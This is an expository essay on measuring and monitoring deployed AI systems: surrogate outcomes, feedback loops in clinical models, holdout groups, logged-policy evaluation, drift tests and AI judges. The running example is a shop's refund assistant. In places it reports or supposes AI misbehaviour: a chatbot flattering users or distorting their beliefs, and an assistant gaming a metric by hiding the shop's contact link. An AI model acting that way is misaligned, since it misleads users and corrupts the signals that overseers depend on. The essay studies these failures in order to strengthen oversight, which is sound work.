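If each month counts 90% as much as the one before, up to 48% of the largest possible difference could still be hidden with N = 6, and up to 11% with N = 20. Most differences would show up sooner than in this worst case, but a shop that cares about customers' loyalty over several years can't learn everything from a rating given when the refund arrives.

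Hindsight also fails if people never find out what happened. A buyer can discover that a television lacks 8K resolution, but someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of a falsehood may go on believing it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to search conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgements, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude had written. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

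Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Where there were signs that harm had actually occurred, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs-up more often than average, but users who seemed to have acted against their own values, or taken on judgements that weren't theirs, did so substantially less often.

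People in the last two groups probably gave low ratings because they had noticed the harm. Some had sent a message drafted by Claude and come back to say "it wasn't me". But the classifiers often relied on such expressions of regret to identify these harms, so the cases they found were almost certain to have low ratings. People who regretted a message but never told Claude wouldn't have been counted.

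The study has other limits. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The people who chose to rate may differ from other users, the classifiers made mistakes, and the researchers could see only one conversation at a time. Although these limits mean the figures don't show that users liked the harmful parts, a high approval rate is still no evidence that such harm is absent, which is a problem for anyone who trains on approval. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that used thumbs-up ratings as a reward and made the model flatter its users.

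Training doesn't have to reward every answer that users approve of. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the replies it scored highest didn't much change how common such answers were. The model was less biased than the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it didn't correct the problem.

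### Predicting a late outcome from an early one

The shop's owner can't wait six months to judge every change to the assistant, but she can use an early measurement to predict the later one. Medical researchers call the early measurement a surrogate outcome. They might use the size of a tumour to predict whether a cancer drug will help patients live longer.

Suppose the shop's records show that 80% of customers are still buying six months after a claim if they didn't have to contact the shop again within a week. Among those who did, only 50% are. If c is the share of customers who make a repeat contact, predicted retention is

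$$80\%\times(1-c)+50\%\times c$$

With the current assistant, the repeat-contact rate, c, is 30%, so the prediction is 56% + 15% = 71%. A new version cuts c to 20%, which raises the prediction to 64% + 10% = 74%. The shop can estimate the benefit at 3 percentage points after a week instead of six months.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give the general version, which can combine many early signals. Let Y be the late outcome, S the early signals and X whatever the shop knew about the customer beforehand. The surrogate index is the average late outcome, in past data, for customers with the same signals and background:

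$$\mu(s,x)=E[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x]$$

The shop then gives the new version to a random half of its customers (W = 1) and the old version to the rest (W = 0). It calculates μ for everyone and compares the averages:

$$\text{predicted effect}=E[\mu(S,X)\mid W=1]-E[\mu(S,X)\mid W=0]$$

Apart from a fair comparison between the two groups, which is a problem of causal estimation, the method needs two assumptions. Surrogacy requires the early signals to carry the whole effect. Once the shop knows S and X, learning which version handled the claim must not help it predict Y:

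$$Y\perp W\mid S,X$$

Comparability requires the link between early and late outcomes to be the same in the old records as in the new experiment. This might not hold for records from before the shop sold glassware, or before customers could fake photos with AI.

The method worked well when Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California for which they had nine years of results. They set aside the late results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from Riverside's early results and the results from three other sites. Employment, earnings and welfare records from the first 18 months were enough to come close to the true long-term effect. The estimated effect on employment also had a standard error 35% smaller than if they had waited for the late results. But all four sites ran the same programme in the same state, which should have made comparability easier to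 satisfy.

### When the early signal stops predicting

The new refund assistant could reduce repeat contacts just by hiding the link for contacting the shop. If 30% of customers still had a problem after the first conversation, as before, but a third of them gave up looking for the link, repeat contacts would fall to 20%, just as if the assistant had improved.

| What the new version does | Repeat contacts | Predicted retention | Actual retention |
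|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 30% | 71% | 71% |
| Solves a third of the remaining problems | 20% | 74% | 74% |
| Hides the link; those who give up are as loyal as other customers with a problem (50% stay) | 20% | 74% | 71% |
| Hides the link; those who give up are angrier (35% stay) | 20% | 74% | 69.5% |

In the last row, the shop would report a gain of 3 points when it had actually lost 1.5. The formula and the records behind it haven't changed, but "no repeat contact" used to mean mostly that the problem was solved, and it now includes people who gave up. Surrogacy fails because retention among silent customers depends on which version they dealt with. It is 80% with the old version and about 74% with the new one, but the shop can't see that difference for six months.

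Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them were also more likely to buy, so clicks predicted sales. But a clickbait advert gets clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding a second signal, such as time spent on the seller's website, should reduce the error in predicting sales, because clickbait is less likely to raise both. The shop could likewise count card disputes and public complaints, or phone some of the customers who didn't write again.

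The prediction can also be wrong when the assistant's improvement is real. Customers who contact the shop twice may have been less loyal to begin with, or have had more complicated orders. If only half of the 30-point difference in retention comes from the unsolved problem itself, cutting repeat contacts by 10 points raises retention by 1.5 points, not 3. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same problem in online services, where hidden differences between users can make surrogates exaggerate long-term effects, or even predict a gain where there is a loss.

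*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. At Netflix, for example, results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as results after two months in 95% of 200 tests. This is reassuring for routine changes, but two months is still fairly short, and companies seldom run long experiments on changes that look bad at the start.

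Changes to content quality matter most here, and their early effects can be the opposite of their later ones. Facebook switched off some of its rules against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of trashy and tabloid-style videos and lost 0.5% of viewing time in the first three weeks, but by three months viewing was higher than in the comparison group.

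Sigerson and colleagues also report a warning about "metric gaming". If people who are active on day 7 of an experiment tend to be active on day 60, a team might start sending a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would go up, but it would no longer be a good reason to expect activity on day 60. This is another example of Goodhart's law. A surrogate that worked for comparing ordinary product changes may fail in the same way once it becomes a training reward, even if no one intends it.

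### Combining a fast signal, a slow one and an audit

There is no standard method for choosing outcome signals. Rao and colleagues write that validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage, and practitioners at their workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies. The following procedure for the refund assistant is one reasonable way to combine the evidence.

1. List the mistakes that would defeat the goal, in both directions. The shop can refuse an honest claim or pay a false one. Cheats don't complain about being paid, so the shop needs a separate signal for fraud.

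2. Choose a fast signal that arrives after the customer has seen the result. Repeat contact within a week of the decision is a fair choice, if the shop counts contacts by chat, email and phone and divides by all claims received. If it also wants ratings, it should ask once the money has arrived or the customer has had time to read the reason for a refusal.

3. Choose a slow signal that is closer to the goal. The shop could record whether customers without a proven fraudulent claim buy again within six months, along with its losses from claims that later turn out to be false. It should keep a small, randomly chosen group on the older version for the whole period. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment for checking a surrogate, and that even a few are valuable.

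4. Audit claims chosen at random, including those that nobody complained about. An employee should decide each one from the photo, order and payment records before seeing what the assistant decided or how it explained itself. For some of the silent customers, the employee should also phone and ask whether the problem was solved.

5. Make the audit large enough to find what it is looking for. If 100 random claims contain no serious error, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. With 300 claims the limit is about 1%, but at ten minutes each they take 50 hours. If the assistant refuses only one claim in twenty, those 300 will include about 15 refusals, so the shop should draw an extra sample of refusals and allow for this when it calculates the overall error rate.

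6. Decide beforehand what to do if the signals disagree. Stoianov and colleagues aimed to close more conversations without an operator, but only while critical errors stayed below 5% of the reviewed cases. The shop could similarly reject any version that raises wrongful refusals above a set limit, however few customers write back. If repeat contacts fall and the phone calls find more unsolved problems, staff should assume that contact has become harder and look for the reason.

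7. Keep the audit independent of training. Stoianov and colleagues turned the errors that experts had found in 674 answers into penalties for the next round of training, which is a sensible use of expensive information. The model has then learned to avoid those particular errors, so the next audit needs new cases and experts who look for other mistakes too.

8. When the six-month results arrive, compare them with the predictions. The shop should recalculate the 80% and 50% figures separately for each version of the assistant. If silent customers are leaving more often under the new version, it should stop using repeat contacts to predict retention until it knows why, and look again at any update that it approved on the strength of them.

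## Separating the system's effect from everything else

Suppose 74% of the shop's customers are still buying after six months. The figure is accurate and close to what the owner cares about, but it doesn't measure how much the assistant contributed. Some customers would have stayed however the shop handled their claim, and others may have stayed because a rival shop closed in the spring. To measure the assistant's effect, she would need to compare the 74% with the share who would have stayed without it.

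That missing share is a counterfactual outcome, which means what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Let Y(1) be a customer's outcome if the assistant handles the claim and Y(0) the outcome if an employee does. The assistant's effect on that customer is

$$Y(1)-Y(0)$$

Only one of them handles each claim, so the shop can observe only one of the two terms, however well it measures. It has to estimate the other from different customers, by running an experiment or making assumptions.

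### Victims of their own success

The problem is worst when a system predicts something that people then act to prevent. Imagine a hospital where a model estimates each patient's risk of a dangerous complication and alerts doctors when it is above 30%. The model estimates a 40% risk for each of 1,000 patients. This is accurate because 400 of them would have the complication if nobody treated them. The doctors treat all 1,000 and prevent half of the complications, so the hospital's records show 200, or 20%.

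An analyst who compares the prediction with the records will conclude that the model predicts twice the true risk. If the hospital retrains it on those records, the new model scores similar patients at 20%, which is below the alert threshold. The alerts for these patients stop, doctors no longer treat them, and the events return.

| Stage | Model's estimate | Alert and treatment | Events per 1,000 patients |
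|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | None | No | 400 |
| Model in use | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| After retraining | 20% | No | 400 |

The new estimate is accurate for patients who receive the treatment. But the hospital uses the estimate to decide whom to treat, so it needs to know each patient's risk without treatment. This is confounding by intervention, in which a prediction prompts care that changes the outcome later used to judge the prediction.

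*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the pressure never drops, the warning counts as a false alarm. The models that prompt the most effective treatment can therefore have the worst measured accuracy.

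The distortion can be large. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the event than to a random patient who doesn't. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) used a published hospital model with an AUC of 0.86 and simulated doctors who treated more and more of the patients it flagged, with increasing success. The measured AUC fell to 0.24, although the model was still just as good at identifying patients' risk without treatment. The simulated doctors had prevented events in many high-scoring patients, so most of the remaining events happened to patients with low scores, which made the model appear to rank patients backwards.

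Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the retraining as well, using the records of 130,000 patients. They set a model that predicts deaths in intensive care to catch 90% of them, and assumed that acting on its correct warnings prevented only 5% of the deaths it caught. After one round of retraining, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged fell from 44% to 27%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. Prevented deaths may not account for the whole drop, because the simulation also assumed that doctors would neglect 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as low-risk, and that those patients would die.

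One model can spoil the data used to train another. In a further simulation by Vaid and colleagues, alerts for kidney injury prevented half of the injuries they caught. This also prevented 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the records used to train a later model that predicted mortality. The later model then produced more false alarms, even though nobody had deployed it.

Real hospital data are harder to interpret than simulations because nobody knows what really caused a change. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts whether patients will be readmitted within 30 days. In the last year of monitoring, readmissions may have begun to fall relative to the predictions. Care could have improved, or the model could have become less accurate. Some patients may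 also have been readmitted to other hospitals, where the researchers couldn't count them.

Still, developers can't assume that every bad result is a sign of success. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside evaluation of the software company Epic's widely used sepsis model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all patients. Successful treatment could in principle lower the measured detection rate this much by preventing sepsis in patients the model flagged. But if the model had really caught 80% of cases, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly nine in ten of those for the measured share to fall to 33%. Few treatments work that well, so it's more likely that the model simply failed to detect most of the cases that make up the gap.

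### Harmful predictions that come true

A harmful model can also look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical centre that has offered radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it.

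To see what happens to the accuracy, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones, and that radiotherapy does nothing for the first group but doubles six-month survival in the second.

| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

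Twenty more people die within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude the deployment had gone well.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if it makes outcomes worse for some group of patients. They prove that a model can be both. In their numerical experiments this happened without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They also work out what a change in AUC means in a simplified setting, where the model relies on one yes-or-no feature, the mix of patients stays the same, and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one:

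| Treatment before the model | Who gets treatment with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the top row and the hospital alert in the bottom one. The same rise in AUC can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on what doctors did before. The table can show after deployment whether a model did harm, but van Amsterdam and colleagues advise against relying on it to approve a new one.

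Developers also check whether a model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 40% of the patients it scores at 40% have the event. In the same simplified setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment can't have improved anyone's treatment, because either it changed nobody's care or the changes made no difference. The hospital should therefore expect a useful alert to lose its calibration. The radiotherapy model loses its calibration too, because it predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them survive. Poor calibration can be a sign that something has changed, but it doesn't show whether the model caused the change or whether the change helped.

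Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prophecy worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for people who have had a stem-cell transplant and now have severe lung failure. They don't get the machine and they die, so the retrained model gives the next such patients no chance. If ECMO improves enough to save them, nobody will find out, because they never receive it. Both this example and the radiotherapy one are hypothetical. They show that the mechanism is possible, but it is still unclear how many hospitals use models that work this way.

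### Selective labels

Many organisations see outcomes only for the people they accept, a problem called selective labels. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant commits a crime while awaiting trial only if it releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other cases in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial audits and content moderation.

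The crockery shop could easily create the problem by asking customers to return the broken item whenever it pays a large refund. It would then be able to verify the damage only for claims it paid. If the assistant wrongly learned to distrust new customers and refused their claims, the shop would not receive the broken items that could reveal the mistake.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can make a model as wrong as its design permits. In the paper's example, which fits lending well, every applicant would repay, but the current model accepts only the one in ten who have a certain feature. A simple model trained on all applicants would score everyone alike. If it is trained only on accepted applicants, who all repay, training raises the score of people with the feature, and the model's simple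 form means that this lowers everyone else's. The model ends up assigning the other 90% the highest risk it can, and more data from accepted applicants would only reinforce the error.

One proposal is for the lender to estimate a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and train the model against the worst case within it. In simulated lending, this performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome visible. The method depends on the range, though, because a range of 0% to 100% is always correct but gives little information, and a narrower one requires outside knowledge. Similarly, when judges or loan officers act on things they don't write down, such as how an applicant behaved in an interview, the data support only a range of possible results, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). An exact estimate requires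 that the recorded facts account for who was accepted, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of either decision.

### Random holdout groups

The most reliable way to learn what happens without a system is to withhold it from a randomly chosen set of cases, called a holdout group. Random selection makes the holdout group and the remaining cases alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded.

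Doctors often leave patients untreated because they look well, so patients who happened to go untreated make a biased holdout group. Deleting the treated patients from the training data has the same flaw. Vaid and colleagues tried that, and also tried marking patients whose doctors had followed a prediction. Neither method restored the model's lost ability to leave survivors unflagged.

In the hospital example, staff could run the model for all 1,000 high-risk patients but hide the alert for 100 of them, chosen at random. About 40 of the 100 would have the complication, which would show that the original estimate was right. Only about 20 would have had it with the alert, so hiding it would lead to about 20 avoidable complications. With such a small group, the true rate without the alert could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%, which only just supports keeping the alert.

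Ansari and colleagues object to this on ethical grounds. Once doctors rely on a tool, it becomes part of normal care, and withholding it at random may put patients at risk. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) reply in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that going without a holdout group can be less ethical. Holding people out confines the harm from poor predictions to them, while a model that nobody can update properly becomes less accurate for everyone.

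They test the argument on a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. If N women are pregnant between one update and the next, and n of them are in the holdout group, the total cost is

$$\ell(n)=k_1 n+k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

Here k₁ is the average cost for a woman without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a woman whose score comes from a model trained on n others. A larger holdout group gives a better score to fewer people. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout size was about 10,000, or 2.6%, though a second method gave about 13,000. The estimates imply roughly 15 to 30 extra cases of pre-eclampsia in the holdout group of 10,000, while using the score prevents several hundred cases in the whole population. These figures are based on published averages and synthetic data, so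 they indicate only the rough scale.

The calculation is a good argument for a health service that cares about the total number of cases. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because the women in the holdout group bear a risk for the benefit of others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that if it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, the hospital can't use a holdout group and must accept a worse model. They consider the method easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, where the harm is small and ordinary care works well. It is easier still to justify for the shop, where an employee handles the claims of customers in the holdout group.

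A holdout group also has to stay separate. Doctors who have seen hundreds of scores may start to guess the score for patients who don't have one. If so, a hospital can assign the holdout patients to doctors who don't use the score.

### Trials of the whole system

The holdout patients let researchers check the model's estimates of untreated risk, while an A/B test shows whether people do better when the system is in use. Companies also use A/B tests to decide whether to release an update. In hospitals, researchers often randomise whole wards or groups of doctors (a cluster-randomised trial) so that doctors don't apply what they learn from the alerts to patients in the comparison group.

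Trials can reveal benefits that accuracy figures can't. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers guided by data on students raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. They also cite a trial in which caseworkers mostly ignored a tool's recommendations of programmes to help people find work. Such a trial may find no benefit even if the recommendations are excellent, so researchers need to record whether staff followed them.

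The main drawbacks of trials are cost and time. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a trial can take several years, by which time patients and treatments may have changed and the model may need an update. A hospital can't run a new trial for every revision.

### Correcting the figures without withholding care

Ansari and colleagues offer a way to check a model while everyone keeps receiving its alerts. They estimate how many events the alerts prevented and add them back. Let D be the event, A an alert, and CE(M) the change in the overall event rate that the model caused. The share of flagged patients who would have had the event without the model is

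$$P(D^{M=0}\mid A)=P(D\mid A)-\frac{CE(M)}{P(A)}$$

Suppose the hospital flagged 1,000 of its 10,000 patients, so P(A) is 0.1. The alerts prevented 200 events, which lowered the overall rate by 2 percentage points, so CE(M) is −0.02. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.40, the correct untreated risk.

In practice the hospital doesn't know that the alerts prevented 200 events. It has to estimate CE(M) from the effect of the treatment and the number of people who received it:

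$$CE(M)=e_{\text{post}}\,t_{\text{post}}-e_{\text{pre}}\,t_{\text{pre}}$$

Here t is the share of all patients who get the treatment, before and after deployment, and e is the treatment's average effect on those who get it. In the example, nobody got the treatment before deployment and 10% get it now, with an effect of −20 points, which gives −0.02 again.

The method's weak point is its estimate of e, the treatment's effect. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, and if the records don't fully show how sick they were, the treatment will look less effective than it is. If the hospital estimates the effect at −10 points instead of −20, the corrected risk is 30% instead of 40%, and the alert looks barely worth having. No test can rule out this bias. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, and it works only for yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per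 patient.

In simulations with a million artificial patients, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones, even when the uncorrected share of alerts that proved right was off by about 65%. But the researchers wrote the rules that the simulated patients followed, so the result supports the mathematics without showing that a hospital could estimate the treatment's effect accurately enough. The method is much more convincing if a randomised trial has already measured that effect in similar patients. Developers can also use such trials to build models that predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment, which avoids much of the confusion.

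### Learning from logged decisions

The shop can use past records to estimate how a new policy would perform before trying it on customers, if the old policy made some of its decisions at random and the shop logged the probabilities. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) recommends recording four things for every decision: the situation x, the action a, the result r and the probability p with which the system chose that action.

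Inverse propensity scoring then reweights the old results to resemble those of the new policy. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the formula, which in this notation is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}\,r_i$$

N is the number of logged cases, and π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the new policy would take the action the old one took. The estimate gives more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often.

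Suppose the assistant has been escalating a random 20% of claims to an employee and deciding the rest itself. The shop is considering a candidate that would escalate 50%. Each escalated claim gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

| Action in the log | Claims | Ended well | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated to an employee | 200 | 180 | 2.5 | 450 |
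| Decided by the assistant | 800 | 560 | 0.625 | 350 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | | 800 |

Under the old policy, 74% of claims ended well, and the estimate for the candidate is 80%. That estimate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, roughly twice what it would be if 1,000 claims had gone through the candidate itself.

The probabilities have to be right for each claim. If the assistant escalates 35% of claims with blurred photos and 5% of the others, the shop must use those figures, not the 20% average. Otherwise it will confuse the difficulty of blurred photos with the effect of escalation. Agarwal and colleagues also warn of a common logging mistake on news sites, where editors sometimes override the system's choice of article and the log records only what the editors chose. The shop could make the same mistake if employees reverse the assistant's decisions.

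Weighting can't help with actions the old policy never took. If the assistant has never escalated a claim under 20 euros, the log has no data on what would happen if it did. Rare actions are nearly as bad. An escalated claim that had a 1% chance of escalation gets a weight of 100 if the candidate would certainly escalate it, so a few lucky results can decide the estimate. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) notes that the problem is worst with many possible actions. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, Douglas and colleagues found that 1,000 records from a policy that concentrated on promising items were as informative as 100,000 records of completely random choices. Many researchers use "doubly robust" estimates, which combine the weights with a model that predicts the results. These are usually more precise, but they still depend on guesswork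 for actions that nobody has tried.

For a language model, this is a reason to randomise a few clear choices, such as whether to escalate or ask for another photo, rather than the wording of replies, which can vary almost without limit. The shop should randomise only between actions it would be willing to defend to the customer. It should never refuse a legally required refund as an experiment.

Good logs can save a lot of testing, because the shop can assess any number of candidates with the same records, while an A/B test needs new customers for each one. But the formula assumes that the result of a claim depends only on how the shop handles that claim. A candidate that escalates 50% of claims would give employees two and a half times as much work, and their 90% success rate might fall. A small A/B test could miss this too, because sending a few customers to the candidate would hardly add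 to the employees' workload. To measure the effect, the shop would have to switch all customers to the candidate in randomly chosen weeks and back to the current system in the others.

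## Monitoring for drift and deciding when to act

A fair comparison shows how well the assistant works at one point in time. The assistant may get worse afterwards, and chance will produce some bad weeks even if it doesn't. The owner needs a way to notice a real decline without reacting to every unlucky week.

The shop can do this in five steps. It first records a baseline of how the assistant performs while people are satisfied with it. It then tracks inputs, behaviour and outcomes separately, and sets a threshold for each. When a figure crosses its threshold, staff look for the cause before choosing a response, which may be to do nothing.

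Inputs are what customers send, such as the value of their claims, and behaviour is what the assistant does with them. Behaviour is worth charting separately because nobody has to label any data to do so. If the assistant refused 5% of claims in March and 9% in April, and the claims look similar, the assistant has probably changed.

In NIST's report AI 800-4 (March 2026), Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current practice. Participants in their workshops also asked how often to check a system and what to do when a monitor finds an anomaly.

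### A test for changed inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of a number, such as the value of claims in a baseline month and in the latest month. Let F₀(x) be the share of baseline claims worth x or less, and F₁(x) the same share for the latest claims. The test looks for the largest gap between them:

$$D=\max_x\,|F_0(x)-F_1(x)|$$

If nothing has changed, D exceeds the following limit in only about 5% of comparisons, where n and m are the sizes of the two samples:

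$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

With 1,000 claims in each month, the limit is 0.061. Suppose 40% of claims used to be for 20 euros or less and now 52% are, perhaps because buyers have learned that the assistant pays small claims that include photos. D is then at least 0.12, well above the limit, so the inputs have almost certainly changed.

A shop has many inputs, and some are categories, such as product type. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) averages D over all the numerical inputs and combines that average with a similar measure for categories into a single drift score.

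The test detects differences without showing whether they matter. With 100,000 claims in each month, a gap of just 0.006 triggers an alert. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared the earlier and later halves of a set of 590,000 transactions and found that 190 of 428 inputs had shifted significantly, but a fraud model's accuracy didn't fall consistently. A team that investigated every shifted input would have spent a lot of time on changes that did no clear harm.

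### Why a changed goal goes unnoticed

For alignment, missing a real change is more serious than raising a false alarm. When the shop's owner stopped putting speed first, the right answers changed but the claims didn't. An input test would therefore have raised an alarm no more often than chance, however many claims it examined.

A fixed test set, a collection of cases with known answers that developers run on every version of an assistant, can lead them to reject the better assistant after the goal changes. Suppose the shop has 1,000 old claims that staff labelled under version 1 of the goal, and version 2 calls for a different action on 300 of them. An assistant that follows version 2 perfectly scores 70% against the old labels, while one that ignores the change can score 100%.

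One developer tested this on a small scale, using a tool they had built in which language models judge whether an edit to a Wikipedia page is noteworthy. The developer acted as the tool's user and deliberately became choosier, labelling 42% of edits noteworthy in the first of four periods and 22% in the last. With its original instructions, the tool's accuracy varied between 35% and 57%. When scripts rewrote the instructions in each period from the accumulated feedback, accuracy reached 77% in the last period, 35 percentage points higher than with the original instructions. In this case, a change in the user's preferences was enough to make the original instructions wrong, and the new labels revealed the problem. This was a single test with one user and a staged change, so other systems may gain much less from rewriting their instructions.

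The shop therefore needs recent claims labelled under the current version of the goal. It can keep the old test set if staff relabel the claims the new version affects.

### Catching a slow decline

Labels cost time, so the shop has to know how many it needs. Suppose that the assistant handled 90% of audited claims correctly last quarter, and the owner wants to know if that falls to 87%. She uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, each period needs

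$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times0.2031}{0.0009}\approx1{,}770$$

labelled claims. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. At ten minutes a claim, this is 295 hours of work per period, and a shop that audits 100 claims a week would need almost 18 weeks. A fall to 80% is much easier to detect, because it takes only about 200 claims per period.

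The cost helps explain why Rao and colleagues list missing ground truth, or verified answers, as a barrier to monitoring and cite a call for methods that need fewer labels. One old method from factory quality control makes good use of the labels that arrive each week. It is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM:

$$S_n=\max(0,\;S_{n-1}+f_n-k)$$

Here fₙ is the number of errors in week n's audit, and k is an allowance halfway between an acceptable number and an unacceptable one. The sum starts at zero. It rises in weeks with more than k errors and falls back towards zero in weeks with fewer, so small excesses can add up over time. Staff investigate when the sum exceeds a threshold, h.

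If the shop audits 100 claims a week, 10 errors are normal and 13 are too many, so k is 11.5. Suppose h is 12 and eight weeks bring 12, 14, 11, 15, 13, 14, 12 and 14 errors. The sum is then 0.5, 3, 2.5, 6, 7.5, 10, 10.5 and 13, and the alarm goes off in the eighth week because 13 is above h. None of these weeks is unusual on its own, since an unchanged assistant would make 15 or more errors about one week in fourteen.

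With these settings, the chart takes about eight weeks on average to detect a rise to 13%, and gives a false alarm roughly once every five years. A higher h means fewer false alarms but slower detection. The chart is faster than a comparison of two periods partly because it treats the 10% baseline as known. If the normal error rate is actually 11%, false alarms come about once a year. The shop would have to audit about 3,500 claims to measure the baseline to within one percentage point.

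If staff run an ordinary significance test every day, the risk of a false alarm grows with each repeat, because the 5% false-alarm rate applies only to a single test. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated such a test after each new observation and got a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1, and the rules ensure that the bets don't make a profit on average if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If staff raise an alarm only when the stake reaches 20, they can check it after every case and stop whenever they like without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

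### AI judges as monitors

An AI judge can read every claim, so labels are no longer scarce, but the judge makes errors of its own. The best judge that Hong and colleagues tested recognised 89.1% of good cases and 61.5% of bad ones. A judge of refund decisions with the same accuracy would pass 84.0% of decisions when 90% were correct, and 82.5% when 87% were, so the measured decline would be about half the real one. The shop would need roughly 9,500 judged claims per period to detect it, compared with 1,770 claims labelled by people.

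A standard correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to AI judges, recovers the true success rate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

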